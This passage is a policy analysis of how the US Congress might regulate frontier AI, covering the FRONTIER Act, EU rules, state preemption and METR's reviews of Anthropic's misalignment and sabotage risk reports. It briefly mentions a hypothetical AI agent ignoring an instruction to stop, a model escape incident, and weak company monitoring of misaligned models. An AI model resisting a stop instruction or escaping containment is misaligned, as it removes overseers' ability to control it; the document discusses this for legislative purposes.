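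The argument also sets no clear point at which lawmakers should stop waiting. The 17 researchers listed four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint of which policies would suit which conditions. Nobody could say with confidence when researchers had reached any of these, so a legislator who wanted to delay could always claim that the work was unfinished.

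### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the companies lawmakers might regulate hold much of the information lawmakers hope to learn. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released a chatbot called Bing Chat that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but did not publicly explain the cause. Nobody was harmed, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the failure.

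A company can also have a good reason to withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with a right to see such data in confidence could use it without publishing it.

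Casper and colleagues add that researchers tend to study what they can measure. Training a model not to insult a group of people is fairly easy, but the model may still associate the group with worse traits, which is much harder to detect. Past safety is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and that record made engineers more willing to discount warnings.

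The companies also do much of the research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not list. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, who went on to co-lead the California group. The article later gained a note that some authors had other affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument was wrong.

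#### Limits on products and limits on procedure

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules generate the missing knowledge.

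They list 15 objectives for governments. One is to set up public AI institutes, and most of the others require developers to write things down and let outsiders check them. For example, a government could require developers to:

- register frontier models with a public body, including models that they never release;
- have independent assessors examine the models and report their methods, access and findings;
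- report periodically on how people use a model after its release, and with what effects;
- record how much computing power they use and where it is;
- state whether they have any procedure for shutting a model down.

The objectives are modest. The last, for example, would only make developers disclose whether they can shut down their models, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to. Courts could also compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would make it risky to be the least careful. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 objectives and the United States met one, the public institute. California has since put several of them into law through SB 53.

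Companies that have no duty to record dangers have a reason not to record them. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. They also cite a 1981 California case that Ford lost after its internal documents about a car's dangers came out.

Casper and colleagues expect the costs to be small because leading developers such as OpenAI and Google have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, such as assessing risks. This argument is weaker for small companies that have promised nothing. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

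Compulsory documents may contain little useful information. The FTC's 2000 survey of websites, for example, counted "This is a secure order form" as a privacy disclosure. Independent assessment is therefore the most important item on the list, but California's legislature declined to require it. Regulators may also collect good evidence and not use it, as the American nuclear regulator did with its updated flood and earthquake estimates.

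### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree on much. The 17 researchers had already supported a registry of models, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues point out that they gave regulators no particular role in these. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" for much the same reason. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature for anyone to insist on proof like the randomised trials that medical policymakers can often wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal of policy in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

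Few of these researchers therefore seriously oppose rules that require testing, records and reports. They still disagree about what to do in the meantime with stronger measures, such as licences or limits on release.

Whether lawmakers should wait depends mostly on whether the evidence will come in time. If AI causes small accidents before large ones, lawmakers can learn from the small ones, and waiting does little harm. The evidence will come too late if the first serious accident is a very large one, or if models change faster than researchers can study them. The latter looks more likely given METR's November assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. At that pace, test results for older models go out of date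 sooner.

### What happened with tobacco

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's defence in the 1960s. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and cite a 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

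Calls to wait for more evidence on AI are worded much like the tobacco industry's calls for more research on smoking, but the state of the evidence was very different. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, American cigarette companies took out newspaper advertisements promising to pay for research into the link, and for the next decade they responded to proposed rules by citing the need for more research.

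In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, set up an expert committee to settle whether smoking harmed health. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and let the tobacco industry, health organisations and government agencies strike names from the list of candidates. Because the companies had been free to reject members, it was hard for them to dismiss the panel. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles. On 11 January 1964 they reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action".

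The Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule within days of the report. In June 1964, five months after the report, it issued a final rule requiring packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. The chairman of the House committee responsible for the subject asked the commission to wait for Congress, and it postponed the rule's start date until July 1965.

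Congress then passed a weaker law. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed on 27 July 1965, required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred the FTC and the states from requiring any other health warning on packets, or any health warning in advertisements until the middle of 1969. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, but cigarette advertisements in newspapers and magazines did not have to carry a warning until 1972, seven years after the FTC's rule would have required one.

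The Surgeon General's committee did not delay regulation. It gave an existing regulator the evidence for a strong cigarette rule, much as the Fukushima task force did for the NRC, and the cigarette rule was ready in five months. The tobacco industry's demands for research delayed regulation before 1964, and a statute delayed it afterwards.

This supports Casper and colleagues' warning that an industry can use calls for evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who had helped to run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". But this history does not show that people who want more evidence on AI are stalling. Scientists in 1964 could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, whereas nobody can do the same for a disaster that has not happened. The scientists who asked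 Congress in 1977 not to legislate on recombinant DNA turned out to be right about the risk.

The tobacco law also shows a weakness in the argument that process rules carry little risk. A warning label resembles the nutrition facts that Casper and colleagues use as their example of a process rule. The label would have been a reasonable first step if Congress had not combined it with a ban on anything stronger. A federal disclosure law on AI could do the same harm if it displaced stricter state laws and Congress then took years to revisit the subject.

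### The choice before Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Inaction will therefore hurt lawmakers politically, at least while the election is recent.

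They have four main proposals to choose from. The steps in each show how long it would take to reach a binding rule.

| Proposal | Steps before a company has a new duty | A precedent for its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Create it, appoint members, report, pass a second law | The 9/11 Commission reported 20 months after Congress created it, and the main law followed 5 months later |
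| Select or joint committee | Create it, hold hearings, then pass a bill | The law on TikTok's ownership took about 7 weeks from bill to signature in 2024 |
| New regulator | Pass a law, appoint members, issue a rule or order | The consumer finance bureau opened a year after the law that created it |
| Direct legislation | Pass one law | The children's privacy law took 4 months from the FTC's report |

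#### A commission with six months to report

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US Secretary of Commerce, makes the most detailed recent case for a commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). She proposes a bipartisan panel, with a first report due in six months. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of AI companies. The panel would work out what the government should do, what developers and the businesses that use their models should be responsible for, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which agreements to seek with other countries, including China.

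Baird would immediately require companies to accept government safety reviews and independent reviewers on their premises, without waiting for the commission's report. This is the best feature of her plan, because it separates the rules that produce evidence from the harder questions. But Congress would have to pass a law to impose either requirement, unless an existing statute already gave an agency the power. She leaves the government's emergency options for the commission to study.

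Baird's historical examples are less encouraging about speed. The commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War reported in 1996, but the main reorganisation of the agencies came only in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September. She also points to a private task force that her former employer, the Markle Foundation, convened in April 2002. Within six months it produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to use parts of it. The recommendations became law in December 2004, 32 months after the task force started.

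If Congress created her AI commission in January 2027 and filled its seats within two months, the first report would arrive that September. If a law followed as quickly as one did in 2004, it would come in February 2028. At the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, those 13 months would bring about as much progress as 26 months did before late 2025. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers one company and one type of task, but it suggests that even a quick commission would be slow if lawmakers take no other action in the meantime.

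The commission's membership could also cause trouble. Sitting lawmakers on the 2010 fiscal commission found it harder to agree than its outside members did, and AI companies would have a say in recommendations about themselves. Baird thinks the industry's own warnings should settle the debate over whether to act, because industries rarely ask for regulation. But several have asked for it, and the law the nuclear industry wanted in the 1950s limited its liability.

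Her plan is still much better than the last serious proposal for a commission. In 2023, a bipartisan group proposed a 20-member panel that would write three reports over two years (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). Congress never created the panel, which would have finished in 2025. Congress passed no general AI law in that time anyway, so the panel might not have delayed anything.

#### A select or joint committee

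A select committee is a group of lawmakers that one chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September 2026 (Keith, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants one to examine jobs, children's safety, elections, energy and national security, among other things, according to his office. Tama found that panels with narrow mandates have more influence, which counts against such a long list.

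In November the idea became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and should consider a select committee (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency that advised Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from Baird's think tank, the Center for American Progress, makes a separate case for a joint committee, focusing on the danger of AI systems that carry out AI research.

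The chairs of existing Senate committees have reason to object to a new AI committee. AI touches the work of every standing committee, so a new one would compete with all of them for hearings, staff and credit. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Waiting for a new committee to get started could delay bills that those chairs are ready to move. Hickenlooper responds that the new committee would complement the others and keep attention on AI.

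Experience suggests that a committee's powers matter a great deal. From 1946 to 1977 Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that could send bills directly to the floor. It handled nuclear legislation quickly, including the Price-Anderson Act, though critics thought it had grown too close to the industry. The House select committee on China, set up in 2023, had no such power. Its leaders wrote the 2024 bill that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and a standing committee approved it unanimously two days after it was introduced. A select committee can therefore work fast if the standing committees agree with it.

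Hickok and Rotenberg add the condition that the process be open. They criticise Schumer for holding much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI in private, as they did at the time. Public hearings would also leave a record that lawmakers could use before any final report, as Congress used Pecora's hearings in 1933 and 1934.

#### A new regulator

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, wants Congress to create a permanent agency to regulate AI. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) suggests that the agency have five members and the power to investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, fine violators and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The agency might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should license AI companies or charge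 them fees to fund its budget.

This proposal would take the longest to set up but would probably work the fastest once in place. After its task force reported on Fukushima, the nuclear regulator took eight months to issue its orders and 97 months to finish the matching rule, so the emergency power is the most valuable part of the design. The 90-day report would also do some of the work of a commission, but the people who wrote it could act on their own findings.

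Sunstein thinks Congress probably cannot make such an agency independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected most limits on the president's power to remove agency heads. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. A president who opposed regulation could also leave the seats empty, as happened with the Medicare payment board.

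He also suggests that the agency might have to weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules. This is sensible for ordinary risks, but it could let companies argue in court that a rule should wait for more evidence. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the agency cannot put a convincing figure on the benefit of preventing one, and a company could challenge the rule as business groups challenged the SEC's rule on shareholder nominations. Congress could avoid this by waiving the cost-benefit requirement for rules that require only testing, records and reports.

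#### Legislating first

Congress could also pass a law without creating a new body first. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Neither effort produced a law before the election. At the time, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that only a weak measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing.

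The new majority improves the odds of passing a bill but doesn't guarantee it. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats, so a contested bill would still need at least four Republican votes and then President Trump's signature. Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen also wants to change Senate procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies cannot stall indefinitely. That would help, but senators would first have to win a separate fight over the rules.

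Direct legislation is the fastest route if Congress has the votes, and Congress has little reason to study testing and reporting duties again. California and New York have already written laws it could borrow from, and researchers who disagree about much else support these duties. A commission or committee would be more useful for stronger measures, which are more uncertain. Van Hollen's plan roughly follows this order, with enforceable rules now and a longer-term framework later. Congress could put the duties and the panel in one statute, so that a slow panel would delay only the stronger measures.

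## Turning AI safety findings into enforceable duties

Congress could require AI developers to test their models, keep records and accept outside review before it settles harder questions such as licensing. The law would have to define those duties precisely enough for a regulator to prove a violation. A researcher may conclude that a company's safety evidence is weak, but a court cannot fine the company for that unless the law specifies who must provide evidence, what it must show and who can judge it.

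Turning a finding into a binding rule takes seven steps, and AI safety research can supply only some of the knowledge they need.

| Step | What lawmakers need to know | What research can supply now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What went wrong, and whether it could happen elsewhere | Incident reports, model tests and outside reviews of a few companies |
| Measurable duty | An action that a company either took or did not take | Good for procedures such as testing and reporting, poor for outcomes such as "the model is safe" |
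| Developers covered | Which companies can create the danger | Counts of computing power, which only roughly track danger |
| Proof of compliance | What a company must show, and how often that proof would mislead | Tests of particular skills, but no reliable test for hidden aims |
| Body that checks | Who has the skill, access and independence to judge | A few specialist organisations |
| Penalty | What a company gains by breaking the rule | Very little, since this is mostly a question of law and economics |
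| Date of revision | How soon the tests will be out of date | Measurements of how fast models improve |

Researchers can measure what models can do much better than what they are inclined to do. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR used such estimates in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

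The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a draft federal bill, points out that nobody yet has the evaluation methods, measures of loss of control or certified assessors that the bill relied on. A law that depends on those tools could not be fully enforced for years. A duty to hand over records can be enforced much sooner, because a regulator can check whether a company handed over a file without knowing whether its model is safe.

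### A review of Anthropic, taken through every step

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a public report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

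METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR published two versions of that review because it expected Anthropic to change its report, and the verdict is the same in the updated version. Both reviews were voluntary, so Anthropic had no legal duty to respond to either.

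METR did not find that Anthropic's models were dangerous, so its October review does not support a rule against releasing them. It found that outsiders could not judge the risk from what Anthropic had published, and that a reviewer who saw more came to a worse view of the company's monitoring. The duty that fits this finding is independent review with full access. A draft might read:

- Every six months, a covered developer must have an approved reviewer assess whether its evidence supports its claims about catastrophic risk.
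- The developer must give the reviewer its unredacted risk report, test results, incident logs and monitoring records, along with access to its models and staff.
- A senior officer must certify that the developer has not held back evidence that contradicts its claims.
- The reviewer must send the full report to the regulator, and publish a version that states whether anything left out affected the conclusions.
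- If the reviewer finds the evidence inadequate, the regulator must decide within 30 days whether the developer has to add safeguards or limit its use of the model.

The statement about omissions has a precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement helps readers decide how far to trust a public version.

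The draft requires a signed certificate because a company could otherwise answer every request for documents and volunteer nothing. A company that signs the certificate while withholding contrary evidence makes a false statement, but it could avoid this by never recording the evidence. The regulator would therefore need to specify which logs a developer has to keep.

Deciding which companies to cover is also a compromise. Twice-yearly expert reviews make sense for a handful of very large companies, but they would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

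The weakest step is proof, because METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If five in every 100 models are dangerous, and a review catches three of them without failing any safe model, then 97 models pass and two of those are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 2%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Reviewers should have to state what they could not test.

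There may also be too few reviewers. If the law covered six companies, they would need at least 12 reviews a year from specialists the same companies want to hire.

Fines suit refusals of access, which a regulator can easily prove. They don't suit inadequate evidence, because adequacy is a matter of judgment and a company would contest any fine that depended on it. For inadequate evidence, limiting use of the model until the evidence improves would work better, because the company would have a reason to improve it quickly. The American ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills had a similar effect on companies that relied on them.

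The regulator should revise the list of required tests and records at least once a year. The duty to accept a review could stay in the statute unchanged.

### Duties in the statute: the FRONTIER Act

The closest thing to this duty in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

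The bill divides developers into tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. It measures revenue and spending on AI over three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish a safety framework and follow it; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
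| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Have a licensed reviewer judge at least every six months whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. METR's criticism of Anthropic was about whether the evidence was good enough, a problem that only the review would catch.

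The bill handles access well. Reviewers would have access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any material limit on what they could see. Their reviews would include models that a company uses only internally. The bill would also close a gap in California's law by requiring companies to report stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt.

The process is weaker after a reviewer finds a problem. The reviewer would send the report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do, and the reviewer another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the reviewer's opinion.

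The process would not force the company to carry out the plan. Penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply to companies that refuse access, fail to hire a reviewer or miss a report, but not to those that ignore the reviewer's recommendations. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill is unclear about whether the reviewer or the developer would have to act.

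Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But METR thought the present risk was probably low, so its October finding would not have justified an order. The bill offers little for cases where the evidence is inadequate but there is no emergency.

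There is a reasonable case against making companies obey private reviewers, who are unelected and can be wrong. The draft duty above avoids this problem by having the reviewer report and the regulator decide. Congress could add that step to the FRONTIER Act in a paragraph.

The start date is a more basic problem. Very large developers would have to hire a reviewer within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. The bill gives the agency 180 days to write the licensing rules but provides no default rule if it misses that deadline. The duty to publish a safety framework avoids this risk because it starts a year after enactment, whether or not the agency has written its rules.

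### The SAFE AI outline and a narrower Senate bill

In November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check on companies' work, and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

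These are largely the same tools as in the FRONTIER Act, but an outline cannot show whether the sponsors have solved the Act's problems. That will depend on details such as what happens when a reviewer finds weak evidence. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Senators have considered a narrower approach. In September, Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill with Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, both Republicans. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to these threats would suit the available science better, because researchers can test whether a model gives useful help with a virus, but it would miss the kind of risk METR was reviewing.

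### Powers for an agency after the 2024 ruling

Congress could instead set a goal and let an agency write the duties. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as American biosafety levels do for laboratories. Officials could then tighten or relax the safeguards without a new law.

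Since June 2024, agencies have had less freedom to interpret the laws that give them their powers. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's view persuasive.

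The case arose because a federal agency made herring boats pay for the independent observers who checked their catch. Congress had let the agency require observers but had not clearly said whether boats in that fishery had to pay for them. An AI law that did not specify who pays its reviewers would invite a similar lawsuit.

Under the ruling, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to act as it finds "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. They still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact, so its conclusion that a model can help someone build a weapon would be easier to defend in court than its reading of the word "model".

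The FRONTIER Act contains both good and bad drafting. It requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model within 180 days, so the agency's definition should carry weight. It also requires companies to report any "loss of control", but it neither defines the phrase nor tells the agency to. If an AI agent ignored an instruction to stop and an engineer shut it down ten minutes later, the agency might call that a loss of control and the company might not. A judge would have to decide, perhaps years after the incident.

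The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents the limits on the agency as deliberate, describing the Under Secretary's power to make rules as "narrow". These limits protect companies from an agency that wants to expand its role, but Congress would have to fix any important gap itself.

### The European code of practice

The European Union put broad duties in a statute and detailed commitments in a code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure.

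The experts who drafted the code took comments from about a thousand participants. They published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and three weeks before the duties began to apply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

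The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so Meta must still comply but has given up a simpler way to do so. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they keep their commitments, while companies that refuse to sign can expect more requests for information.

To enforce the duties, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. At the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last about two and a half years for the fine to reach $900 million.

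The code's safety chapter generally requires companies to use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it could excuse many companies in the years when outside review matters most. Companies send their full safety reports to the Commission and publish at most a summary, so outsiders depend on the regulator to notice gaps between the public and private evidence like the one METR found.

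The European approach would have turned METR's October finding into a duty most easily. The statute already requires companies to assess and reduce the risk, and the Commission can ask for better evidence or order a change without waiting for an emergency. But the approach depends heavily on the Commission being willing to confront some of the world's largest companies.

### Precise rules and broad duties

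A precise rule is easy to enforce, but it can become outdated as the technology changes. With a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, a company knows exactly whether the law applies to it, but better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, yet it allows only increases. If small developers began to train dangerous models below the threshold, the agency could not lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can also add individual models that fall below it.

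In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that tying the law to heavy spending on AI spares smaller innovators needless paperwork. But spending is a better guide to who can afford to comply than to who is dangerous.

Recent accidents also tempt lawmakers to write precise rules. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include a duty to contain models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty is sensible, but a list of the technical controls that would have stopped one escape may not prevent a different one.

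A broad duty lasts longer than a specific one, but it's harder to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects $100 billion in benefits from a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model would pass as long as the chance of the disaster was below 10%. No nuclear regulator would license a reactor on those terms. Nobody can reliably calculate such a probability, and the company would supply most of the figures.

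Congress can reduce the problem by writing precise procedures into the statute and leaving the technical content to documents that are easier to revise. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a reviewer's right to see unredacted files will not become obsolete as models improve, but the choice of tests will, so it belongs in an agency rule or a code. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since it sets the deadlines in the statute and requires the agency to review its requirements for safety frameworks every year.

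### Whether a federal law should override the states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in nearly the same areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the target is those three states' laws. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

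The sponsors' earlier June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July bill's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date, so states could not step in after three years if the federal agency did little.

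Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, argues that uniform standards are better than different rules in each state. Without them, companies would have to file similar reports in several places. In return for uniformity, the federal bill would require audits, which California's legislature declined to do. The SAFE AI sponsors want the federal rules to be a floor that states can build on. Maloy, the Republican among them, wants Utah to be able to write its own rules, so the dispute does not split simply along party lines.

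Overriding state AI laws now would also cut short what states can learn from them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The timing of the override of state laws matters as much as its scope. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the June draft could displace state laws before the federal rules existed, and the July bill has the same flaw. It sets no later date for the override, which would therefore begin when the bill became law. The Under Secretary would then have up to 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, companies might not have to report most serious incidents to any state or federal office.

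Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty is in force. Delay would then hurt companies that want a single national standard, since they wouldn't get one until the agency finished its work.

### Companies as the source of the evidence

Regulators will depend on AI companies for most of the evidence about their models, and companies also try to influence the rules. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it. A company's draft can contain useful technical knowledge, but lawmakers should check what it would have prevented in past incidents.

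The FRONTIER Act would also create a conflict of interest, because developers would hire their own reviewers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 crash, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. To limit the conflict, the bill would make reviewers prove their independence before they get a licence. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would also shield reviewers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

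The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a reviewer's findings. That power would be more useful if the agency had its own experts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing of frontier models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does with large banks and nuclear plants. Resident examiners see decisions as companies make them, though they can become too friendly with the people they watch.

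Employees are another check on what a company tells its reviewers. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill does not give whistleblowers a way to report violations, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but that channel would not clearly cover an engineer who knew that a company had hidden test results from its reviewer.

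Congress could restore those protections and let the Under Secretary assign reviewers and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges developers a fee to cover registration costs, so raising it would require little new administration. Companies would still supply the evidence but would no longer choose who examines it.
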